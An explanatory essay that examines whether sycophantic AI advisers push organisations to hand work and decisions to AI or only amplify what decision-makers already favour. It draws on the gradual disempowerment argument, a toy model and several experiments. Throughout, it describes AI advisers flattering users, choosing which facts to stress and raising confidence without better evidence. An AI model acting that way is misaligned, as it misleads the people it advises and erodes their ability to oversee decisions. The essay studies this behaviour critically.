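# Does AI sycophancy push people towards delegating to AI, or only amplify what they already want?

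## AI advisers, delegation and sycophancy

An AI adviser is a computer system, usually a chatbot that runs on a large language model, that a person consults before making a decision. Some of these decisions are about AI itself, such as whether to buy an AI system, what work to give it, and how closely a human should supervise the result. Language models tend to agree with the person asking, which is called sycophancy. Sycophantic advice might speed up the transfer of work and authority from people to machines, or it might only strengthen opinions that people already held.

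The *principal* is the person or body that an AI adviser serves and that makes the final decision. *Delegation* means giving an AI system a task or decision that a human would otherwise handle. Tasks and decisions need to be distinguished because a principal can delegate many tasks and still make every decision.

A hypothetical hospital director already uses software to draft the staffing plan, which sets how many nurses work on each ward on each shift. A senior nurse reads the draft, changes what looks wrong and signs it, so the director has delegated a task but not the decision. A supplier now offers her a version that sets staffing without human sign-off, which would delegate the decision too. Before replying, she asks an AI adviser whether to accept.

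She could come to that conversation as a *keen principal*, who is tired of overtime bills and arguments about rotas and hopes the adviser will confirm the plan. Or she could come as a *reluctant principal*, who distrusts a system that nobody on the ward can overrule at three in the morning and hopes for reasons to refuse. The wards, the budget, the offer and the evidence about the staffing system are the same in both cases. Only her *leaning* differs, meaning the option she favours before she takes any advice.

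### The gradual disempowerment thesis

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose its influence over its own future step by step, as AI replaces people in the economy, the state and culture, without any AI system seizing power. This argument is a reason to care about the combined effect of very many decisions like a hospital's staffing plan, even though one such plan matters little to anyone outside the hospital.

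Kulveit and colleagues argue that modern societies serve human interests as well as they do partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. But they put more weight on a cause nobody intends, which is that economies, states and cultures have always needed people to function. An institution that runs on human work has a reason to keep humans alive, educated and tolerably content, and that reason weakens if machines do the work.

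Pay for labour makes up about 60% of US national income and consumer spending about 70%, so people mostly produce things for other people, who can pay because they work. If AI systems come to do the work more cheaply, households will receive less money and firms will have less reason to make what households want. Governments also depend on people. A government that relies on its citizens' taxes has an interest in their productivity, and one that needs soldiers and police has to maintain good relations with them. Kulveit and colleagues offer rentier states as a partial precedent. These governments live mainly on oil or similar revenue and answer less to their citizens as a result. A state that lived on taxes from AI profits might also become less answerable to its citizens. Culture has depended on people too, because beliefs and practices needed people to carry them on, so those that ruined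 their communities tended to disappear with them. That limit weakens once AI systems can create culture and pass it on among themselves.

None of these steps requires malice or a plan. A firm adopts AI because it costs less, a ministry because it works faster, and Kulveit and colleagues stress that the drift can continue while every individual system follows its instructions correctly. They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may grow richer while deciding less and less, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to secure even basic needs. They also doubt that one institution would make up for the loss of influence over another. If the state supports citizens who have lost their wages, for example, those citizens rely on it even though it no longer depends on them.

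This argument is based on reasoning about incentives, supplemented by historical analogies, and nobody has measured the whole process. The stronger conclusion depends on every large institution becoming less dependent on people at around the same time, but the oil states show only that a government can do so.

Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the law currently is. They describe this as one way humans could keep formal authority while losing actual control.

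### Greenblatt's argument from AI advice

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, drew nearly the opposite lesson from AI advice in online comments on the paper. He assumes what people in the field call single-single alignment, meaning that developers have learned to build an AI system that reliably serves the wishes of one person or organisation. Given that, he doubts that gradual disempowerment would continue to completion.

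He argues that people will train AI systems to give advice and will ask them what is likely to happen under various ways of running a company or a government. If the answer is that an arrangement would leave humans with no power at all, he expects people to choose a different one.

The argument is appealing mostly because it depends on few assumptions about human nature. Shareholders, board members and officials like having power, and Greenblatt expects that motive to be enough, even if nobody is public-spirited or makes a deal with a rival. Someone who controls an organisation will rarely agree to put an AI in charge of it on terms that end her own control. She will also want any AI that runs it to be honest, at least with her. Some people may ignore the warnings or be deceived, but he expects at least some others to keep their power.

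Greenblatt thinks it is fine to let AI systems make decisions, and that what matters is who ultimately controls the organisation and gets to spend the profits. So the hospital director could give up sign-off on staffing without losing anything important in his sense, provided that she or the board could see what the system was doing and take the authority back. She needs her adviser to forecast whether the hospital will still be able to take it back in three years, when the senior nurses who knew how to build a staffing plan have left.

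He writes that the argument is not airtight and might not apply to problems that take coordination to solve. He also worries about people using AI to grab power from other people. Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, grants a related point, which he credits to Greenblatt and others, that AI agents serving one person or organisation will at some stage start working on this problem for those they serve. The main reply in the paper's defence is that even good advice would fail, because competition would remove the organisations that stop to follow it.

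### Why the argument needs unwelcome answers

Greenblatt's argument protects the hospital only if the director asks about control as well as cost and the adviser forecasts correctly. The adviser also has to give her the forecast even if she would rather hear something else, and she has to act on it.

A warning changes the outcome only if it reaches someone who was about to go ahead. The reluctant director was going to refuse the supplier anyway, so warning her adds little. The keen director needs the warning, but to her it is bad news. An adviser that gave bad news only to people who already expected it would not change her decision.

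Greenblatt's argument therefore depends on something close to a *candid adviser*, one that says what the evidence supports, whatever the principal hopes to hear. He makes an exception for plainly misaligned AI systems, such as ones that intentionally give bad advice or make no real effort. A sycophantic adviser fits neither description very well, because it could be useful on most questions and slant its answers only when the principal's hopes are apparent.

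A defender of Greenblatt can reply that such an adviser isn't aligned with its principal, since the director presumably wants to keep her authority more than she wants a pleasant conversation. That seems a fair reading of his assumption, but it means the reassurance holds only if people have candid advisers and use them. Another commenter on the paper was pessimistic, arguing that if a developer builds an AI that flatters wherever it can avoid getting caught, some people will choose it. And a leader set on a policy may never ask anyone who would object. The commenter's example was Hugo Chávez, who could have asked the best economists in the world about price controls in Venezuela and either did not ask or did not listen.

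### What sycophancy is and how training can produce it

*Sycophancy* is an AI system's tendency to agree with or approve of what the user believes, wants or has done, beyond what the evidence warrants. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, define it similarly, as excessive or uncritical validation of a user's assertions, and they distinguish agreement about facts, judgements and feelings. The director's adviser could be sycophantic in any of these ways. It might accept a wrong figure she gives for overtime costs, endorse her view that the nurse's signature is a formality, or assure her that her impatience with the nurses is justified when that impatience is driving the plan.

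Sycophancy also differs from hallucination, in which an AI system makes claims with no basis in reality. Every sentence of a sycophantic answer can be true, and the problem may be which facts it puts first and which it leaves out.

The word "sycophancy" suggests a motive, and Du and colleagues caution against assuming that AI systems have one. A human flatterer wants a promotion or a favour, whereas an AI system's agreement comes from its training data, the objective its developers optimised and their design choices. Du and colleagues also point to other differences that matter for advice. AI systems mostly agree after the user has revealed a view, whereas a skilled human flatterer would anticipate it. A model that begins with a counter-argument will often abandon it when the user presses. The exchange is also normally private, so no colleague is there to express doubt.

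Training on human approval can make a language model sycophantic even if no one intends it. Developers first train the model to predict text, and many then adjust it with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the standard version, the model writes two or more answers to the same question and people mark the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those marks, and the developers adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. People approve of accurate answers, but they may also like answers that agree with them, and they can't always check which answer is accurate. Agreement then helps predict approval, so the reward model learns to score it highly and the language model shifts towards agreeing.

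Training can turn a mild preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model. Suppose that raters choose the more agreeable of two equally accurate answers 60% of the time (odds of 1.5 to 1). Training usually aims to maximise the reward score minus a penalty, weighted by a number β, for departing from the original model. At the mathematical optimum, this multiplies the model's odds of giving the agreeable answer by 1.5 to the power 1/β. If β is 0.1, the odds rise about 58-fold, so a model that was evenly split before training would give the agreeable answer about 58 times as often as the other. These numbers are invented, and real training may not reach the optimum.

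Du and colleagues' account of how sycophancy arises is theoretical, and they did not test it experimentally. How often current models behave this way has to be measured. The mechanism they describe rewards agreement with users, whatever views those users hold, and does not specifically favour AI or delegation.

### The two rival claims

Suppose the adviser is sycophantic in the sense just defined. The keen director writes that the supplier's offer looks excellent and asks for help presenting it to her board. The adviser praises the plan, leads with the savings and mentions the loss of the nurse's sign-off in one line near the end. The reluctant director writes that she feels uneasy about removing the nurse's sign-off and asks whether she is right to. The adviser praises her caution and leads with the risks. A candid adviser would give both directors the same assessment.

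Two claims compete over what happens when many principals take advice of this sort.

On the first view, sycophantic advice only *amplifies*, moving each principal further in the direction she already leans. It would strengthen the reluctant director's refusal as readily as the keen director's enthusiasm.

On the second view, sycophancy favours delegation in practice, even if the adviser would agree with anybody, because most decision-makers already want to delegate or because competition rewards the organisations that do.

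## How amplifying a preference differs from pushing in one direction

The two claims differ over how advice affects principals as a group, from the most reluctant to delegate to the keenest, so one conversation with a keen director can't show which is right.

### A small model of advice

The model is an invented illustration, much simpler than any real conversation, and its numbers measure nothing. Let x stand for a principal's leaning on one question, such as whether to drop the nurse's sign-off. It runs from −1 (firmly against delegation) to +1 (firmly in favour), and 0 means no leaning at all. After advice, the principal's position is

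y = b + g·x

The number b is the *directional bias*, a push towards one option that is the same for every principal. If b is 0.2, advice pushes them all 0.2 towards delegation, including those who dislike the idea. The number g is the *gain*, which multiplies the principal's initial leaning. A gain of 1 leaves leanings as they were, a gain between 0 and 1 pulls them towards the middle, and a gain above 1 strengthens them, which is *amplification*. With b at 0 and g at 1.5, a keen director at 0.4 moves to 0.6 and a reluctant one at −0.4 moves to −0.6.

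Each principal therefore moves by y − x, which equals b + (g − 1)·x. Averaging over all principals gives

average shift = b + (g − 1)·mean(x)

where mean(x) is their average leaning. If b is zero, the average moves only when the leanings are already lopsided. With a gain of 1.5 and an average leaning of 0.2, the average position rises by 0.1. If the average leaning is −0.2, it falls by 0.1, and if keen and reluctant principals balance, it stays put. (The formula fails near the ends of the scale, since nobody can go past 1, so a very keen group has less room to move than it implies.)

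Sycophancy could therefore favour delegation in practice even if b is zero. If most decision-makers are keen to delegate, mean(x) is above zero, but the same adviser would slow delegation in a profession full of sceptics. The argument from competition is that mean(x) changes over time, even if the adviser doesn't, because of which principals end up running the organisations that grow. Only the separate suspicion that AI models favour AI whatever the user wants requires a positive b.

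A person has a separate x for each question. The hospital director might be at 0.6 on letting software draft the staffing plan and at −0.4 on dropping the nurse's sign-off. An adviser that amplified both leanings would make her more willing to let software draft the plan and less willing to let it make the final decision.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, derive a related result for beliefs. They consider a user who updates her beliefs by the rules of probability on whatever evidence she thinks she has. She starts with a little evidence, guesses how something works and tells the chatbot her guess. An unbiased chatbot would ignore the guess and report fresh examples from the world, which would bring her closer to the truth. The sycophantic chatbot instead produces examples she would expect to see if her guess were right, and she mistakes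 them for independent evidence.

When Batista and Griffiths average over all the guesses such users might make and all the examples they might receive, the average belief in each hypothesis does not change, so the users as a group have learned nothing. Each user, however, keeps receiving examples that fit her own guess and grows more confident in it. In their everyday example, a chatbot is likely to give an affirming answer whether a person asks if films are getting longer or if they are getting shorter.

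That exact cancellation depends on the derivation's assumption that users state each hypothesis with a probability equal to their confidence in it. A principal who is 70% confident that delegating is right would then voice the opposite view 30% of the time. Real principals may instead always state the option they favour. Suppose this principal does, and each example from the chatbot has a 60% chance of supporting that option and a 40% chance of supporting the other. Her confidence is then about 71% on average after one example, and it keeps rising with further examples. A group in which most people initially favour delegating would therefore drift towards it even if the chatbot favoured neither option itself, much as the formula for the average shift implies.

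### Why firmer refusals may not offset new delegations

An average change in how people feel doesn't always show what they do. If the director feels slightly warmer about the supplier's contract, the outcome changes only if that feeling gets her to sign.

In this example, six principals have leanings that balance around zero, and each delegates only if her final position is above 0.5. The table gives their positions with no advice, after amplification, and after a directional bias of 0.2 with no amplification.

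| | No advice | Amplification (b = 0, g = 1.5) | Directional bias (b = 0.2, g = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal 1 | −0.6 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Principal 2 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| Principal 3 | −0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Principal 4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Principal 5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Principal 6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Number who delegate | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Amplification leaves the average at zero, but the number of delegators rises from one to two because Principal 5 moves from 0.4 to 0.6. The three reluctant principals become more reluctant, which doesn't change what they do because they were already going to refuse.

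Amplification can raise, lower or leave unchanged the number of people who delegate, depending on where the threshold lies. Suppose the software is on by default, and a principal turns it off only if her position is at or below −0.5. Without advice, five of the six principals leave it on. After amplification, Principal 2 moves from −0.4 to −0.6 and turns it off, which leaves four. If the threshold is exactly zero, amplification changes nobody's choice.

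So amplification increases delegation where people need conviction to delegate, and reduces it where they need conviction to refuse. The hospital director would have to sign a new contract and face her nurses, which suggests she would need strong conviction to delegate. An office manager whose software supplier has switched on an AI agent in the latest update would instead need conviction to refuse. I doubt anyone could say from first principles which situation is more common.

 

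The last column of the table shows why counting delegations can't distinguish the two mechanisms. A directional bias of 0.2 produces the same two delegators. The mechanisms differ only in their effect on the reluctant principals, who become less reluctant under directional bias and more reluctant under amplification. This could matter when the supplier calls again next year, because a principal at −0.9 will be harder to persuade. The new delegators may find it difficult to stop delegating.

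*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports an experiment on how talking to a chatbot affects people who lean different ways on a decision. Its 1,500 participants faced decisions of 30 kinds, from sharing money with a stranger to forecasting the stock market, though none about delegating to AI. Participants first said which of two ways they were leaning, "up" or "down", and then made the decision, in some cases after a conversation with a chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann estimated the effect of the conversation separately for each group. They call the difference between the two effects the change in polarisation.

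In the small model, suppose the two groups start at m and −m. Advice moves the group leaning up by b + (g − 1)·m and the group leaning down by b − (g − 1)·m. Subtracting the second shift from the first cancels the directional bias b and leaves 2(g − 1)·m, so the change in polarisation measures the gain g but not the bias. A chatbot that only pushed everyone equally towards one option would leave polarisation unchanged.

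### The choice of comparison

Whether an adviser pushes people towards delegating also depends on what they would have done otherwise. In the examples so far, the alternative was getting no advice. Greenblatt's argument relies on people hearing candid forecasts, so the advice should instead be compared with those forecasts.

Suppose the evidence about the staffing system sits at −0.4 on the same scale, moderately against dropping the sign-off, and candid advice moves each director halfway towards it. A keen director at 0.6 ends at 0.1, and a reluctant one at −0.6 ends at −0.5, so their average falls from 0 to −0.2. A sycophantic adviser that left both directors where they started would have no effect compared with no advice. Compared with candid advice, it would leave the keen director 0.5 higher and the reluctant director only 0.1 lower, making them 0.2 more favourable to delegation on average.

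If the evidence is instead at 0.4, candid advice moves the keen director to 0.5 and the reluctant one to −0.1, for an average of 0.2. The sycophantic adviser still leaves both where they were, so the average leaning towards delegation is 0.2 lower than with candid advice. When leanings balance, an adviser that only confirms them keeps people from following the evidence, whether it favours delegation or not.

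If directors delegate only above a threshold, sycophancy can lower the average support for delegation and still add a delegator. With a threshold of 0.5, evidence at 0.4 is favourable but too weak to justify delegating. Candid advice would take the keen director to exactly 0.5, so she would refuse, while sycophantic advice would take her to 0.6, so she would delegate.

In the example, the candid adviser moved everyone halfway to −0.4, which is the same as setting g to 0.5 and b to −0.2. A directional bias in the model's sense can therefore come from good evidence, and it is a fault only where it departs from what the evidence supports. An adviser can also be sycophantic without amplifying anything. The sycophantic adviser that left both directors unchanged had a gain of 1, twice the candid adviser's.

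Amplification doesn't prove sycophancy either. Both versions of the hospital director have the same evidence, but two real directors might not. If one leans towards the system because a trial on her wards went well, and the other leans against it because a trial on hers went badly, honest advice could strengthen both preferences.

In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the measured effect of sycophancy on polarisation depended on the comparison. Some participants talked to an ordinary chatbot, and others to one that the researchers had instructed to help people feel confident in their leaning. Compared with no chat, the more sycophantic chatbot had no measurable effect on the gap between people with opposing leanings, but it left the gap wider than the ordinary chatbot did.

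A director who doesn't consult an AI system may ask her deputy, who may flatter her too. The economics paper *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) explains why subordinates conform to a supervisor's opinion when the firm relies on subjective judgements of their work. As the Overcoming Bias blog post *Why Yes Men* summarises it, a boss wants her employee to work hard on estimating some quantity. If nobody will ever learn the true value, she can only reward him for coming close to her own rough estimate. He then gains by working out what she thinks instead of studying the problem.

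If a sycophantic AI adviser replaces a deputy like that, little may change. So predicting what will happen as AI advisers spread requires comparing them with the advice they replace. Judging Greenblatt's reassurance requires comparing them with a candid adviser instead.

### When a candid adviser would recommend delegation

Candid advice would not necessarily warn people against delegating to AI. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, the researcher Tom Davidson objects that the paper seems to treat handing decisions to AI as bad in itself. He writes that humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that an aligned AI could do better on every count. He adds that handing decisions to it could even increase people's effective control over their situation, and that refusing could be a grave mistake.

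His claim covers decisions as well as tasks, and it depends on the AI being aligned. For instance, he would want a human to be the ultimate owner of an AI-run company unless there were strong evidence that the AI was deeply aligned. The hospital example illustrates a modest version of his point. If the software sets safer staffing levels than the nurses do, and the director can still see and reverse its decisions, dropping the sign-off might give her more influence over what happens on the wards.

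In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) makes a longer case for giving AI most high-stakes decisions. The blogger expects future AI systems to be more virtuous and intelligent than people, and to decide quickly enough to keep up with very rapid technological change. The post compares this handoff to representative democracy, in which voters already give power to others.

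The essay also sets conditions. There should be strong evidence that the systems aren't scheming. Their preferences should be fairly stable and change only for good reasons, and the blogger thinks current systems lack such preferences. They should also have made good decisions where less was at stake, such as in running a company. Before any complete handover, people should spend a period making high-stakes decisions mostly in consultation with AI.

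By those standards, a candid adviser today would recommend against handing over most high-stakes decisions, and a later one might recommend it. In the model, the evidence would move from negative to positive. A sycophantic adviser that never changed would then encourage more delegation than a candid one now, and less later. Neither essay shows that the evidence will move in this way, and someone who values human self-government for its own sake could object to handing over these decisions even if the AI systems made them well.

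This makes a single recommendation hard to interpret. When an AI adviser tells the director to accept the supplier's offer, the advice could reflect good evidence, her own enthusiasm or a directional bias towards AI. These three causes would produce different advice if circumstances changed. A candid adviser would recommend against the plan after a bad trial, a sycophantic one would do so if she arrived with doubts, and one with a purely directional bias would still recommend it in both cases.

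Davidson also tries to construct the best case against his own view, and flattery is part of it. He imagines companies selling AI systems that subtly flatter and manipulate people into using them more, while most customers lose interest in hearing the truth about what they are giving up. States want AI that justifies their competitive choices, so no trusted system warns anyone as disaster approaches. In this story b can stay at zero throughout, because people's leanings move towards delegation as their culture changes, and the advisers agree with them at each stage.

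Davidson found the story more convincing than he had expected, but he still doesn't think the danger is large. AI systems will have to be truthful wherever users can check them, and he thinks this honesty might well carry over to other questions. He also expects employees of AI companies to want truthful systems for their own use. The director can check her overtime bill within a month, but she will have to wait much longer to find out whether her hospital could still write a staffing plan without the software. Honesty would therefore have to carry over to the kind of forecast she needs.

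### Undecided, guarded and divided principals

If a principal has no leaning, x in the formula is zero and y equals b, so the gain has no effect on her. This holds only if she stays neutral throughout the conversation, and she may not.

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated a user who starts out equally confident in two options, one of which is true. In each of 100 rounds she voices an opinion, choosing each option with a probability proportional to her current confidence in it. The chatbot has no goal of convincing her of either option. When it responds sycophantically, it makes whichever claim, true or false, most strengthens the opinion she has just voiced.

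If every reply is sycophantic, the user becomes confident in the false option about half the time, depending on which opinion she happened to voice first. This very rarely happens with an impartial chatbot, which reports a relevant fact picked at random. Restricting the sycophantic chatbot to true statements reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, because the chatbot can still choose which truths to mention.

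Chandra and colleagues assumed that users don't at first suspect the chatbot of flattery, but warning the simulated users also helped only partly. These users are idealised mathematical models, so the simulation shows that the process is possible but doesn't measure how common it is. It does show how an adviser with no directional bias could split a group of undecided directors into two confident camps. If only confident directors sign contracts, some who would otherwise have done nothing will delegate.

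An undecided director's opening remarks may not be random, either. If she first hears about the staffing system from its supplier, she may start the conversation by repeating the supplier's case, and sycophantic advice would then strengthen that leaning. Across many undecided directors, this would look like a directional bias in the AI, although the direction came from the supplier's sales pitch.

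A director who already has a preference might try to hide it. *Why Yes Men* similarly recommends that the boss in Prendergast's model keep her opinion to herself until the last possible moment. An adviser that can't tell what the director hopes to hear can't tailor its answer to match, so any push in that answer must come from the evidence or from a directional bias.

Hiding a leaning is hard because people may not notice it in their own wording. Batista and Griffiths describe earlier research in which people searched the web for phrases such as "caffeine health risks" instead of the neutral "caffeine health effects", without noticing the slant. Similarly, a director who asks how to persuade her nurses to accept the new system reveals that she favours it, even if she doesn't say so.

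A director may also prefer to reveal her opinion. *Why Yes Men* points out that real bosses usually make their opinions clear, and suggests this is partly because their own superiors judge them by whether their subordinates agree. A director who needs her board's approval could want the AI adviser's endorsement for the same reason. The advice might then bring about the delegation by persuading the board, without changing her own position.

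A principal with conflicting wishes is the hardest to place on the scale. Suppose the director wants her hospital to outperform the private clinic across town and also wants to stay in charge of her hospital. The first wish alone would put her at 0.6, and the second alone would put her at −0.6. Placing her at zero would treat her like someone who doesn't care, when she cares a great deal about both.

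A sycophantic adviser responds to whichever wish she expresses, so its advice depends on the mix of questions she asks. If three of her four questions are about cutting costs to beat the clinic and one is about control, the leaning she reveals averages 0.3, though she would call herself evenly split. It seems plausible that many principals ask more about costs than control, because overtime bills arrive every month and a loss of control may show only after years. That would tilt the advice towards delegation even if the adviser had no directional bias.

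The adviser could also please her by denying that her wishes conflict, assuring her that she can drop the sign-off and remain fully in charge. Davidson's point implies that this could be true if the system is aligned and she can take the authority back. A candid adviser would say whether it was true of her hospital. If it wasn't, the adviser would have to ask how much control she was willing to give up for the savings, because the evidence alone can't determine that.

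When the principal is a body such as a hospital board, the conflicting wishes may belong to different people. Kulveit, replying under Davidson's post, argued that it matters whom an institution's AI systems are aligned to. If they serve the institution itself, the people nominally in charge may come to approve whatever the systems propose. If they serve one leader, that person gains power over everyone else. A sycophantic adviser to the hospital raises the same problem on a small scale. The board has no single leaning for the adviser to agree with, so it may agree with whichever member is typing.

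## Would a flattering adviser also strengthen reluctance to delegate?

The argument that sycophancy has no direction of its own has three premises. The first is that a sycophantic adviser agrees with a principal's leaning whatever it is. The second is that leanings about delegation run both ways, and the third is that the adviser adds no push of its own towards AI. If all three are true and the leanings roughly balance, sycophantic advice makes keen principals keener and reluctant ones more reluctant, and the average opinion stays about where it was. (The number who delegate can still change, since that depends on how much conviction a decision takes.)

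If the first premise is false, an adviser might praise the keen hospital director's plan but argue against the reluctant director's doubts, which would promote delegation even if directors were evenly split. Experiments on any kind of decision can test this premise because it is about agreement itself, whereas the other two depend on who the decision-makers are and what AI models favour.

The argument also assumes that agreement changes what people choose. An adviser who agrees with the reluctant director strengthens her reluctance only if she leaves the conversation more reluctant than she entered it.

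### Whether the agreement follows the leaning

Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment tested both the premise and the assumption on an unusually wide range of decisions. They recruited 1,510 US adults online in March 2026 and gave each of them ten tasks, drawn at random from 30. The tasks came from an earlier study by other economists, so Conlon and Schwardmann couldn't choose ones that suited a particular result. The tasks included deciding how many tedious counting jobs to accept, how much of $1,000 to put into a stock fund, and whether to support a policy that would raise household incomes but cause 10% inflation. Most tasks had real money at stake.

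After stating their leaning, participants either decided straight away or first talked to the ordinary chatbot or the more sycophantic one. Both chatbots had instructions to be friendly and brief, and the more sycophantic one differed only in the added sentence about helping people feel confident in their leaning. Every participant did three or four tasks under each of the three conditions, in random order. The chats lasted about three minutes and began with a prewritten message that described the task and stated the participant's leaning. Participants could edit this message but mostly didn't.

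To measure sycophancy, Conlon and Schwardmann listed 201 arguments for one option or the other and had a separate language model check which ones the chatbot raised in each conversation. They report that the ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning. Their table of estimates shows that this figure is the sum of two smaller gaps. The chatbot raised a typical argument for the "up" option in 41% of conversations with people leaning up and 27% of conversations with people leaning down, a gap of 14 points. It was about 15 points more likely to raise a typical argument for the "down" option with people leaning down than with people leaning up.

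So the ordinary chatbot favoured people's leanings by almost the same amount in both directions, as the first premise predicts. Still, 38% of the arguments it raised in an average conversation went against the person's leaning, compared with 23% for the more sycophantic chatbot.

The ordinary chatbot's level of sycophancy was fairly typical. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies, and each gave more supporting than opposing arguments on average. About two-thirds were somewhat less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot, and none was as sycophantic as the version with the extra instruction.

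On this evidence, a director who tells her adviser that she feels uneasy about dropping the nurse's sign-off should get about as much support as one who is keen to drop it. Models could still respond differently when the decision is about using AI, and tasks about savings and coffee can't test for that.

### What agreement did to choices

The ordinary chatbot supported people's leanings, yet people acted on them less after talking to it. Without a chat, the choices of people leaning up and people leaning down were about 1.03 standard deviations apart. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's choices on a task normally vary.) A three-minute conversation with the ordinary chatbot narrowed that gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. The more sycophantic chatbot left the gap almost unchanged.

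The table splits the results by leaning. For choices and confidence, the figures are differences from no chat, in standard deviations. A positive number means people moved further in the direction they already leaned, and a negative one means they moved back. Confidence is how sure people were that the right answer lay on the side they had leaned towards.

| | Ordinary, leaning up | Ordinary, leaning down | More sycophantic, leaning up | More sycophantic, leaning down |
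|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of raising a given supporting argument | 41% | 39% | 48% | 42% |
| Chance of raising a given opposing argument | 25% | 27% | 16% | 15% |
| Change in choice | −0.11 | −0.10 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Change in confidence | −0.07 | −0.01 | +0.07 | +0.05 |

The changes in choice were nearly symmetrical. In the model y = b + g·x, the gain g was about 0.8 for the ordinary chatbot and about 0.97 for the more sycophantic one. Both gains are below 1, so neither chatbot amplified people's leanings. The directional bias b was close to zero for both.

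That near-zero bias is an average over 30 tasks in which "up" meant different things, so opposite pushes in different tasks could cancel out. Conlon and Schwardmann find signs of this when they group the tasks by type. In financial tasks, the ordinary chatbot lowered the choices of people leaning up by 0.17 standard deviations and left those of people leaning down roughly unchanged. The more sycophantic chatbot did much the same. In moral tasks, where "up" usually meant being more generous or cooperative, the more sycophantic chatbot raised the choices of people leaning up by 0.14 standard deviations and may have slightly raised those of people leaning down. A chatbot can agree with both sides about equally and still shift one kind of decision in one direction.

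Most specialists did not expect the overall result. Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers, mostly in economics, psychology and computer science, and asked how a sycophantic chatbot would affect people's choices. Of the researchers, 82.3% predicted that it would push the two groups apart.

Conlon and Schwardmann think the ordinary chatbot brought people's views closer together because it was still informative. Someone leaning towards an option has probably overlooked some arguments against it, so the few the chatbot raises can influence them more than its many supporting arguments. Consistent with this, people's errors in the seven tasks with a correct answer were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after talking to the ordinary chatbot.

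More flattery produced less convergence, but it should have produced more if the explanation were that people noticed the flattery and recoiled from it. Extra time to think doesn't explain the result well either, because convergence was no larger in tasks that people spent longer on.

The instruction to support people's leanings, which was the only difference between the two chatbots, still reduced convergence by about 0.18 standard deviations. The experiment had no even-handed chatbot, so it can't show how much the ordinary chatbot's milder sycophancy reduced convergence. But across tasks, each extra percentage point of supporting arguments went with about 0.011 standard deviations less convergence. If that pattern continued down to an even split of arguments, an even-handed chatbot would have brought the groups roughly 0.13 standard deviations closer together than the ordinary one did.

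The figure for the more sycophantic chatbot also combines different results from two OpenAI models. The older GPT-4o still drew people together by about 0.12 standard deviations, while GPT-5.2 pushed them apart by about 0.05, which could be chance. Chance would not easily explain the difference between the models, so a system that more thoroughly follows an instruction to flatter might eventually amplify people's choices.

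These results suggest that an ordinary adviser would slightly soften the reluctant director's refusal by mentioning some of the case for the staffing system, and would dampen a keen director's enthusiasm about as much by mentioning some of the case against it. A more sycophantic adviser would leave both doing roughly what they would have done alone, so the keen director, who is the one who needs a warning, would still go ahead with the plan.

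Advice may not affect some decisions at all. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of any winnings to give to a malaria charity. Discussing the choice first with ChatGPT or another person made no overall difference to what they gave, compared with discussing it with nobody. The experiment didn't vary how sycophantic the advice was. The group without advice never stated an initial preference, so advice could have led generous people to give more and reluctant people to give less without changing the overall result. If the director's choice is like a charitable donation, where people may have settled views about what they owe to others, an adviser's agreement might not affect it.

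### Confidence without better evidence

A flattering adviser can make someone surer of a decision without changing it. In the bottom row of the table, the more sycophantic chatbot raised people's confidence in their own side whichever way they leaned, although for those leaning down the increase was only marginally larger than chance would produce. This is the clearest sign of amplification in Conlon and Schwardmann's results.

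People's extra confidence doesn't seem to have come from knowing more. In tasks with a correct answer, the more sycophantic chatbot reduced errors by less than the ordinary one, though the difference was uncertain. In tasks with no correct answer, it made people more certain of their final choice than the ordinary chatbot did.

Batista and Griffiths studied confidence using a task for which they had set the correct answer. Their 557 participants played a version of a well-known psychology game in which players try to discover the hidden rule behind a sequence of three numbers. The first sequence was always 2-4-6, and the rule was that all three numbers must be even. Many people guess something narrower, such as "numbers that go up by two". In each of three rounds, participants stated their best guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. Between rounds, a chatbot gave them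 another sequence.

The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and had five versions. The first chose sequences that fitted the participant's guess, so someone who guessed "up by two" might see 8-10-12. The second chose sequences that didn't fit the guess but did follow the real rule, such as 2-8-14. The third ignored the guess and worked through a prepared list of random even numbers. The fourth was the ordinary chatbot, with no instructions about which sequences to pick. The fifth had instructions to praise the participant's thinking enthusiastically.

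| Version of the chatbot | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Sequences that broke the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Sequences that fitted the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 5.9% | +5.4 |

With the enthusiastic version, 11.8% found the rule.

The ordinary chatbot's results resembled those of the version that Batista and Griffiths had designed to confirm people's guesses. The ordinary chatbot's users became slightly more confident, and fewer of them found the rule than in any other group. They differed greatly on both measures from people shown random numbers, which supports the idea that people learn when they see evidence chosen without regard to what they already think. Comparing sequences that fitted the guess with sequences that broke it gives weaker evidence, since the difference in how many people found the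 rule could be chance.

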